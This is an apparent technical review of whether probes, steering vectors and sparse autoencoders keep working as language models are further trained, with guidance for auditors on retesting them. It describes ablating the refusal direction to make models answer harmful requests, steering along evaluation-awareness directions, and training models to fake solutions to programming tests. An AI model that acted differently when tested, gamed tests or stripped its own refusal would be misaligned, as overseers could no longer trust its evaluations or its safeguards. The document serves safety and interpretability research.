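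The geometry allows this. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.70 to some reference has a component of length 0.70 along the reference and one of length 0.71 perpendicular to it. The cosine gives no information about the direction of the perpendicular component, which accounts for more than half of the squared length, so two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.70 with the same reference can be at right angles to each other. The dialogue vector's effect may come partly from its perpendicular component, or the general-prompt vector's perpendicular component may work against caving. The vectors may also differ in length, since the researchers added the first two at their natural size, and that alone could explain some of the gap. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the cosine by itself is uninformative here, which seems right for cosines from 0.6 to 0.75.

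### Accepting matches that are false

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often a match that the researchers deliberately broke still passes a similarity criterion. They used four pairs of layers from Pythia language models of different sizes, from 70 to 410 million parameters. For each pair, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's on half of a set of Wikipedia texts, then evaluated it on the other half. A map passed if either its held-out R² or the CKA between the two models exceeded 0.5. R² is the share of variance the map predicts, and it is negative when the map does worse than always predicting the average.

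Each pair of layers was then given five false matches. The intervention test changed the first model's activation at one position, applied the map to that change and added the result to the second model. The map passed if the median correlation between the resulting changes in the two models' outputs exceeded 0.2. Each pair of layers had 480 such interventions. The table gives medians over the four pairs.

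| Claimed match | R² | CKA | Correlation of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Map fitted on shuffled pairs | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Genuine map, then a random rotation | −0.96 | 0.61 | −0.01 |
| Map to random numbers with matching covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Map to an untrained model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

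The similarity criterion accepted 12 of the 20 false matches, while the intervention test rejected all 20 and accepted all four genuine maps. CKA depends only on the two sets of activations, not on the map, so four of the five kinds of false match leave it unchanged. In three of the four pairs of layers, the genuine CKA was above 0.5, so all four of these false matches passed, which accounts for the 12.

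The headline figure is therefore partly due to the rule, which accepted a map if either score was high. Held-out R² alone accepted only 2 of the 20. Even when R² was scored on the same inputs used for fitting, more data made it more reliable: it accepted 80% of the false matches with eight inputs and 20% with 8,192. More data can't help CKA in the same way, because CKA, unlike R², doesn't depend on the map. But R² isn't a safe substitute for intervening either, since the map fitted on disjoint text predicted most of the variance and transferred none of the effect.

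These models were trained separately, so transferring a vector between them requires a fitted map. Copying a vector unchanged between two training stages assumes that the map between them is the identity. CKA would be the same if the correct map were a 90-degree rotation, so it can't be used as evidence for the identity over a rotation.

CKA can also miss differences in how networks perform the same task. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small image networks to recognize handwritten digits, half of them with an extra objective that pushed each unit to specialize in one digit. Both groups had about 98.5% accuracy and a CKA of 0.976 relative to the ordinary networks. But a measure of how the units are organized by their responses was 0.50 for the specialized networks, compared with 0.96 for the ordinary ones. The specialized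 networks also classified 28% of heavily blurred digits correctly, compared with 32% for the ordinary ones.

The behavioral difference is small, and the networks are tiny. The organization of individual units also matters less for residual-stream directions, which don't need to line up with single coordinates. But in this controlled experiment, the researchers deliberately changed the internal organization and CKA stayed the same.

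### Rebuilding one model's activations with another's features

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so researchers often reuse one from the base model after post-training. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) did this for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, citing earlier tests in which base-model autoencoders transferred well to instruction-tuned models. In one of those tests, on Mistral-7B's chat version, the base autoencoder explained 61% of the variance and the chat model's own explained 69%. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its prediction loss by 0.10 for the base autoencoder and 0.08 for the chat model's own. The base autoencoder therefore preserved the model's predictions almost as well, even though it explained clearly less of the variance.

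Those figures exclude a few extremely large activations, mostly at the first token and at line breaks. These occur at less than 1% of positions, but including them reduced the base autoencoder's explained variance to 32%, while the increase in loss reached only 0.14. Yeo and colleagues exclude the first token for the same reason. Base autoencoders failed altogether in the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during post-training.

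Reconstruction can also collapse without the loss of any direction. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that after standard fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the original autoencoder left more than 100% of the variance unexplained and about 80% of its concepts disappeared. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had changed the basis of the representation.

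A much simpler change, adding the same vector to every activation, can push the unexplained variance above 100%. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 10 and the autoencoder's squared error averages 2, leaving 20% unexplained. If fine-tuning adds a vector of length 3 to every activation, in a direction the autoencoder neither reads nor writes, the average squared error rises by 3² to 11, which is 110% of the variance. Every probe would still rank the inputs in the same order. Disappearing concepts are better evidence of a real change, though a constant shift in other directions could also switch features on or off. Subtracting each model's average activation before computing the score would separate a shift from a rearrangement.

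*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses a frozen autoencoder to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and tracked changes in both the raw activations and the autoencoder's features. They correctly reason that any change in the features must come from the model, because the autoencoder stays fixed. The same logic applies to a frozen probe, and the autoencoder works like thousands of probes at once. But a feature's activation can change because something else now overlaps with its direction, so the change alone doesn't show that the model treats the concept differently.

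Good reconstruction is also limited evidence that features keep their meaning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder's explained variance levelled off early in training, while its feature directions were still close to their random starting points. Many different sets of directions can evidently reconstruct the same activations, so reconstructing the chat model's activations well doesn't show that the chat model uses the base model's features.

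The null-controls paper adds a test of what individual features do. The researchers labelled each feature by the next token on which it was most concentrated, then removed the feature's contribution and checked whether predictions of that token suffered more than other predictions. This confirmed the label for 45% of 405 features, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels were therefore informative, but the test did not support more than half of them. Limits of the test may explain some of this shortfall, but in the two model layers where its positive controls worked, it detected 90% of directions known to matter and still supported only 40% of the labelled features. When the researchers counted a feature as supported if either removing it or switching it on had the expected effect, the overall figure rose to 70%.

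Yeo and colleagues intervened on base-model features inside the post-trained models, looking for features whose suppression would make the models answer harmful requests. Picking the features with the highest cosine to the refusal direction worked in Llama but failed in Gemma, probably because it favored features near the layer where they had extracted the direction. They succeeded in both models when they used cosine only to shortlist ten features in each layer, then chose 20 features from the combined shortlist by their estimated effect on the start of the response.

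The base model's refusal vector, a mean difference, had little effect in Llama Instruct, but their result suggests that other base-model directions may work, since some features learned from the base model control refusal after post-training. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the Llama autoencoder has 32,768 features in each layer, the researchers chose among them using the post-trained model's own refusal direction, and a combination of 20 features can approximate many directions that had no special role in the base model.

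### When equal representations guarantee equal function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes a serious theoretical case for similarity scores by proving that representational similarity is sufficient, though not necessary, for functional similarity. It calls two representations similar if, once you have either, the other adds no information about the input. Two such representations also hold the same information about any property that the input determines, such as whether a statement is true, because the property can be computed from the input and computing can't create information.

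The converse doesn't hold, because two models can do a task equally well while discarding different irrelevant details. That fits the example in which CKA was 0.02 and the probe worked perfectly.

Three conditions limit what the theorem says about a copied vector:

- The two representations must hold exactly the same information. A CKA of 1 guarantees this, but 0.9999 does not, as the example with a replaced low-variance coordinate shows.
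- The input must fully determine the property.
- The reader must be ideal, meaning that it extracts everything a representation contains and can be a different reader for each model.

The last condition separates the theorem from a transfer test, because the theorem allows a new probe to be trained on the recipient and the transfer test does not. At a rotation of 90 degrees, the two models in the earlier example are representationally similar in Almudévar and Ortega's sense, and a new probe trained on the recipient does as well as the donor's did. The frozen probe, however, has an AUC of 0.50 on the recipient.

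Their framework also makes this difference precise. It measures information relative to a set of permitted readers, so two models may give different results with a limited reader and the same results with a more flexible one. In their analysis of stitching, the score depends on which connecting maps are permitted. If all linear maps are allowed, rotating the activations doesn't change the score. If the activations must be left unchanged, the calculation becomes a frozen-probe test, which subtracts the probe's prediction loss on the donor from its loss on the recipient. Transfer tests are therefore the strictest in this range, and refitted probes are more lenient.

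Strictness is useful here because a model's later layers have fixed weights and respond only to certain directions. As a result, a base model can misjudge negated statements that a probe classifies perfectly.

For practical use, Almudévar and Ortega suggest dividing the stitched model's accuracy by the unmodified model's accuracy in each direction and taking the lower result. They require both directions because one model may contain everything the other needs without the reverse being true. Transfer should be run both forward and backward for the same reason. Their ratio doesn't subtract chance. If the stitched model scores 60% on a two-way question and the unmodified model scores 90%, the ratio is 0.67, although only 10 of the 40 points above chance remain.

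*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) similarly uses a kernel alignment score to bound the error after stitching. This bound also assumes a fitted map between the models, so it supports using similarity scores to predict whether a vector could work after conversion, but it doesn't cover copying the vector unchanged.

### Functional tests can mislead too

According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026), *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) found that networks trained to rely on different visual cues could still be stitched together successfully. This challenges the idea that stitching avoids the problems of similarity scores by measuring what a combined model does.

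The usual method trains a connecting layer between the two networks, and a good result can come from what that layer learns rather than from similarity between the networks. Suppose every red object in the training images is a circle and every blue one is a square. One network classifies by color and the other by shape. The connecting layer can learn to map the first network's representation of red to the second network's representation of circle, and the combined network will classify the images perfectly, even though the two networks use different features that are only correlated in the data.

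Athanasiadis and colleagues propose training the connecting layer on altered images. Starting from random noise, they construct an image that the first network represents almost exactly as it represents a real one. These images keep only what the first network responds to, so a second network that relies on a different cue will respond to them differently, and the connecting layer trained on them should do badly on real images. With this change, stitching gave lower similarity for networks that use different cues. The results also suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial images are less like ordinary networks than earlier studies had found. The experiments cover only image classifiers with the same architecture.

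The lesson for language models depends on whether the researcher trains a map between checkpoints. Laubrock joined checkpoints of one model directly, with no connecting layer that could learn to translate between unrelated cues. A fitted map, like the one Duan used to repair probes, could learn that translation. But even without a map, a frozen probe that detects alarming words instead of harm can still transfer.

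### When a cheap score is enough

Some questions need no intervention. If the activations on the test prompts have barely moved, the researcher can put a limit on how much a frozen probe's scores have changed. For weights w, the change in a probe's score on any prompt is at most the length of w multiplied by the distance the activation moved:

|w·h′ − w·h| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h′ − h‖.

If a probe's weight vector w has length 1, no test activation moved by more than 0.1 between stages, and no original score was within 0.1 of the threshold, the probe gives every test prompt the same label as before. Checking this takes one run of each model on the same text and no ground-truth labels. Unlike CKA or the average cosine, the check measures distance in the coordinates that the probe reads, and it depends on the worst prompt instead of the average. The guarantee doesn't cover steering.

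A cosine is also adequate for deciding whether a rotation is large enough to matter. If the rescaled mean differences of the two checkpoints have a cosine of 0.98, the simple model with round classes predicts a loss of about 2% of the class separation, which is too small to notice in most test sets. At 0.7, the prediction is too imprecise to use because the loss depends on the directions of the change.

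Similarity scores also help researchers choose where to run the slower transfer tests. With 30 layers and 20 checkpoints, there are 600 layer-checkpoint pairs. Computing CKA or a cosine for each is easy, but steering at each would take weeks of generation and grading. A sharp drop between neighboring checkpoints is a sensible place to start. A flat curve is a weaker guide because the score could stay high even if a low-variance coordinate changed, so researchers should also run the transfer test at a few points where the score stayed high.

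## Judging whether a probe or vector will survive further training

Suppose an auditor has a harmfulness probe that came from a base model and still works on the instruction-tuned version. When the developer trains that model further, the auditor has to decide whether to keep using the probe. Its survival so far looks like a reason to expect that it will survive again, but that inference depends on three premises:

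- The successor inherits the weights of the model on which the probe works.
- The next round of training is of the same kind as the last.
- Nothing in the next round works against the direction.

Even if all three are true, losses can accumulate over several stages. The largest turn that Tsatsos measured in a safety direction, 35 degrees, leaves a cosine of 0.82 with the original. If a second and a third stage each turned the direction by the same angle, in unrelated ways, the cosine would fall to 0.67 and then 0.55. If a probe trained afresh at each stage always had an AUC of 0.93, and activations within each class varied equally in all directions, the frozen probe would score 0.89 after one stage, 0.84 after two and 0.79 after three. An auditor who compared each score only with the previous one would see three modest falls and could miss the total drop of 0.14.

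Real training stages are less regular than this. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied whether models represent that someone is testing them. At each stage of Olmo 3's post-training, they computed a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. Nearly all of the change in direction happened during supervised fine-tuning. The base model's direction had a cosine with the later ones of only 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. The directions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and in the final reasoning model had cosines of at least 0.998 with each other.

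A vector from the fine-tuned checkpoint would therefore be almost identical to the reasoning model's own. Yet when Heidari and colleagues steered each checkpoint with its own direction, the effect grew at every stage and became concentrated in fewer layers. An old vector could still point the right way but need a different strength or layer. The cosines probably also overstate how similar the directions are, since the paired prompts differ by only a few words and raw cosines can depend on a few large coordinates.

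### Successors that inherit the weights

A new version of a model may not be trained from its predecessor's weights, because a developer can pretrain a new base model and release it under the old family name. The auditor should therefore ask which checkpoint the new version started from.

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) followed probes through the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 8B. The probes predict from a model's activations on a question whether it will answer correctly, so developers can track progress without generating answers. The researchers made the labels by sampling eight answers to each question on six benchmarks. The best probe was a small transformer that receives the language model's activations layer by layer.

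A probe trained at step 200,000 of Olmo 3's pretraining had an AUC of 0.764 at that step and 0.751 on the final checkpoint. A probe from step 1,400,000 scored 0.778 there. In Apertus, a probe from step 400,000 scored 0.743 on the final checkpoint, while a probe trained on that checkpoint scored 0.786, giving a transfer ratio of 0.85. Another design, which makes the prediction by adjusting the language model's own weights, fell from 0.674 to 0.568 in Olmo 3. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to later training changing the weights the adjustment was fitted to.

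They conclude that the link between activations and correctness is a property of the architecture and doesn't depend on particular weights. That seems too strong. Some questions are hard for every checkpoint, so a probe that detected question difficulty would rank them well at any stage. One of their own experiments fits this simpler explanation. They added random noise to the weights of the checkpoint at step 800,000 until its average score fell from 0.50 to 0.29. The probe still ranked the questions almost as well, with its AUC falling only from 0.789 to 0.760. But it missed most of the drop in the average score, predicting a fall from 0.52 to 0.46.

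The result also provides little evidence about linear probes for a concept. The researchers' linear probe for correctness had an AUC of 0.58 even on the checkpoint where they trained it, and they did not apply it to later ones.

### Training of the same kind

Two training runs can both be called reinforcement learning and change a model by very different amounts. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos excluded had barely changed from their base models. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a large change in Qwen3-0.6B after group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model was a public checkpoint trained on grade-school mathematics. By the last layer, the original and trained models' activations on the same prompt had an average cosine similarity of only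 0.49.

Nabi also computed the direction that separates 200 reasoning problems from 200 factual questions in each model. Averaged over the 28 layers, the difference-of-means directions before and after GRPO had a cosine similarity of 0.45, or an angle of 63 degrees. In one layer, the cosine similarity was 0.17. Directions from trained probes gave almost the same average.

These figures only describe geometry. Nabi fitted new probes to the trained model, and their AUC of 1.00 shows that the distinction was still decodable. But the study did not apply the base model's probe to the trained model, and it did not steer either model. The cosine alone isn't enough to predict how well the base model's probe would have worked. If each class is spread equally in all directions and the classes are 6 standard deviations apart, the base model's probe would have an AUC of 0.97 at this angle. If they are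 4 apart, it would have 0.90. The trained model's own probe would look almost perfect in both cases. Nabi saved both models' activations on the same 400 prompts, so testing the base model's probe on the trained model would not require running the models again.

A classifier that used only word frequencies reached an AUC of 0.991, so the direction may mostly reflect vocabulary. Nabi also acknowledges having no control directions like those Tsatsos used.

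Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about GRPO in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*. They trained four instruction-tuned models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. For seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, they divided the length of the mean difference after training by its length before. Supervised fine-tuning shortened it for several concepts, while GRPO mostly preserved it. Behavior also changed more after supervised fine-tuning, by an average of 5.0 percentage points across 60 combinations of model and alignment measure, compared with 1.5 after GRPO.

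The two studies are compatible because a mean difference vector can change direction without getting shorter. A preserved separation is therefore not enough to justify reusing an old probe.

Elcock and colleagues also found that during supervised fine-tuning, activations kept moving away from those of the starting model even when some behaviors partly returned to their original levels. A model can therefore change internally while still behaving like its predecessor, so behavioral tests can't replace retesting the probe.

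### One recipe with different content

Even with the same training method, the result can depend on the subject of the training data. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about an AI system with a particular habit, with the aim of giving the models that habit. They used about 40,000 documents for each of four habits, such as self-promotion or faking solutions to programming tests. In "native" training, they trained the post-trained model directly on the documents. In "grafting", they trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model.

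Before this training, they fitted truth probes to the unmodified post-trained model with 1,600 true and false statements on four subjects, including cities and Spanish translations. They then tested the frozen probes on the trained models with statements unrelated to the new habits. The table gives the AUC averaged over the four habits. The probes were trained on plain text, and the other columns are formats in which people might use the model. PRISM-4 is the fictional AI system in the documents.

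| Model | Plain text | No system prompt | Generic system prompt | PRISM-4 system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.975 | 0.966 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.934 | 0.915 |
| Qwen3-14B, native | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.975 |
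| Llama-3.3-70B, native | 0.964 | 0.939 | 0.950 | 0.944 |

Nutter and colleagues conclude that the probes kept their accuracy. That is fair for the grafted Llama model, but in Qwen, native training lowered the probe's score by 0.08 to 0.10 in every format except plain text. An auditor who retested only on plain text would have seen a drop of 0.02.

The probe's scores also differed between habits, which the averages don't show. Without a system prompt, the probe scored 0.930 in the Qwen model natively trained for self-promotion and 0.835 in the one trained to be optimistic with certain users. Retraining the optimistic model with two other random seeds gave 0.842 and 0.827. Quadrupling the rank of the LoRA update, which lets it make more complex changes, gave 0.813. So the loss recurred across runs, and it varied more with the content of the documents than with the rank of the update.

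The test was probably easy, since the probes scored 1.000 on the unmodified models in plain text. But when the researchers left one of the four subjects out of the probe's training and tested on it, the average for Qwen was 0.947. They also tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, and the AUC was still 1.000 after either kind of training. That result covers only one habit, one training run, and plain text.

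A frozen probe's score can also fall even if the probe still works, because training changed what the model believes. In another test, the researchers applied the truth probe to statements about whether real and invented people, companies and objects exist. Its AUC for telling them apart fell from 0.84 in the unmodified Qwen model to 0.65 after native training. The model's own answers also changed, from giving made-up entities a 6% chance of being real to giving them 60%, so the probe may have been correctly tracking a changed belief. A retest therefore needs some prompts for which the new training should have changed neither the correct labels nor how the model treats them.

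### Training that works against the direction

Training can undo the effect of a steering vector without touching the vector. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built steering into the weights of five instruction-tuned models and then trained the models further. To suppress refusal, they removed the refusal direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream:

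W′ = W − r rᵀW,

where r is the unit refusal direction. This has the same effect as ablating r while the model runs. In Qwen3-14B and SOLAR-10.7B they removed only part of the direction, by an amount that varied between layers. Separately, they strengthened a direction for brevity so that models gave shorter answers when asked to be brief.

They trained each edited model in two ways. One was 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers are refusals. The other was about 420 steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. They measured how much of the steering effect remained:

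preservation = (original − after training) ÷ (original − after steering).

Llama-3.1-8B refused 96% of harmful requests before the edit, 1% after it and 51% after supervised fine-tuning, so preservation was (0.96 − 0.51) ÷ (0.96 − 0.01) = 0.47. A value of 0 means that refusal returned completely.

| Model | Refusal suppression, after supervised fine-tuning | Refusal suppression, after reinforcement learning | Brevity, after supervised fine-tuning | Brevity, after reinforcement learning |
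|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.56 | 1.01 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −0.04 | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.96 |

Fine-tuning left the edit almost intact, reversing on average 0.4% of what the researchers had removed or added along the steering direction, and never more than 0.79%. In the Llama models, where they had removed the direction completely, it is still nearly absent. Those models refuse about half of harmful requests, so refusal must have returned through another mechanism, and ablating the old direction no longer prevents it.

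Glass and colleagues attribute the pattern to the training data, in which a small number of refusals was enough to work against the edit, while few examples encouraged long answers. This fits the three Llama models but not Qwen and SOLAR, where brevity mostly or entirely disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. An auditor can search the next round's data for examples that oppose a behavior, but finding few of them doesn't guarantee that the behavior will survive. The columns also don't provide a fair comparison of training methods, since the two methods used different data and, as the researchers point out, different settings.

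The experiment also differs from the auditor's situation because these models trained with the edit already in place, so any refusals they learned had to work without the missing direction. Normal training does not impose this constraint, so when an auditor applies the vector afterwards, the model's refusals may still depend on the old direction.

A developer can also deliberately train a model to resist steering along a direction. Glass and colleagues cite one earlier defense that trained models to keep refusing under simulated ablation and another that used fine-tuning to spread out the refusal signal. Both blocked steering-based attacks without removing the direction. A refusal vector that worked well on one release is an obvious target for this kind of hardening in the next.

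Developers who want a direction to stay usable can try penalizing change during further training. Elcock and colleagues added a term to supervised fine-tuning that penalizes shifts in next-token predictions away from the original model's. At the strongest setting, the average drift on alignment measures was 2.3 percentage points, half the drift without the penalty. Moderate settings also restored some of the lost separation between harmful and harmless requests. However, the penalty also limits wanted changes, and they did not test whether it keeps an old probe working.

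### A retest before reuse

Neither a probe's record nor a description of the new training reliably predicts whether the probe will survive, so the auditor should test it on the successor. About 150 positive and 150 negative prompts are enough for a useful estimate. If the true AUC is 0.90, the 95% interval is about ±0.04, compared with ±0.06 for 50 of each. The prompts should be in the format people will use with the model, and a text-only classifier should do clearly worse on them than the probe.

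The auditor compares the frozen probe with a new one fitted to the successor model, and tests the new probe only on prompts not used to fit it. Using the frozen probe's past score as the baseline would hide accumulated losses.

A probe that passes still needs a new threshold. Setting the threshold takes more prompts than measuring AUC, but they can be ordinary prompts known to be harmless. With 1,000 of them, a threshold set to flag 1% will have an actual false-alarm rate of roughly 0.5 to 1.7%. With 300, the range is about 0.2 to 2.4%.

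If the auditor also relies on the vector to change behavior, they need one steering experiment that compares the old vector, the successor's own vector and several random vectors of the same length. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction separating tests from real use affected three tasks, and matched random vectors reproduced none of the effects. The researchers also checked the steered model's competence with 500 general-knowledge questions and found a modest loss of accuracy.

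The experiment should test the vector at several strengths. Nutter and colleagues trained a weight update on a base model using bad medical advice, then added it to the post-trained model. With the update at its original strength, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 0.13% of the time. At three times that strength, it did so 15.8% of the time and stayed mostly coherent. They tested a weight update rather than a steering vector, but an old vector could also appear to have no effect because it was applied too weakly.

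The table lists the decisions that follow. The margin of 0.05 is the loss that Duan counted as a failure, and an auditor who depends heavily on the probe may want a smaller one. The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results.

| Result on the successor | Decision |
|---|---|
| The frozen probe is within 0.05 AUC of the new one, and both work well | Keep the probe and set a new threshold |
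| The frozen probe is more than 0.05 behind, and the new one works well | Stop using the old probe and switch to the new one |
| Both probes do badly | Stop relying on a linear probe at this layer, and try other layers before concluding that the information is gone |
| The old vector works, but at a different strength | Keep the vector with the new strength |
| The old vector does no more than random vectors at any strength that leaves the text coherent | Stop using the vector, even if the probe passed |

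A developer who builds steering into a model's weights has to measure the behavior again after each round of training. Inspecting the edit is not enough, as shown by the models that resumed refusing.

### Which models and recipes the evidence covers

Most of these experiments used open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the GRPO study used one with 0.6 billion. Llama-3.3-70B is the largest model with frozen-probe results in several prompt formats. The training was also light by the standards of commercial models. Glass and colleagues ran 1,024 steps of supervised fine-tuning, and Nutter and colleagues made one pass through about 13 million tokens for each habit. Long reinforcement learning runs could move directions much further than the training in either study did.

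Results from small models could also fail to hold for large ones. Native training reduced the truth probe's AUC less in Llama-3.3-70B than in Qwen3-14B in every chat format, but the two models differ in family and training as well as size. Companies do not usually give outside users access to the activations of closed models, so an external auditor would need the developer to run the retest or grant access.
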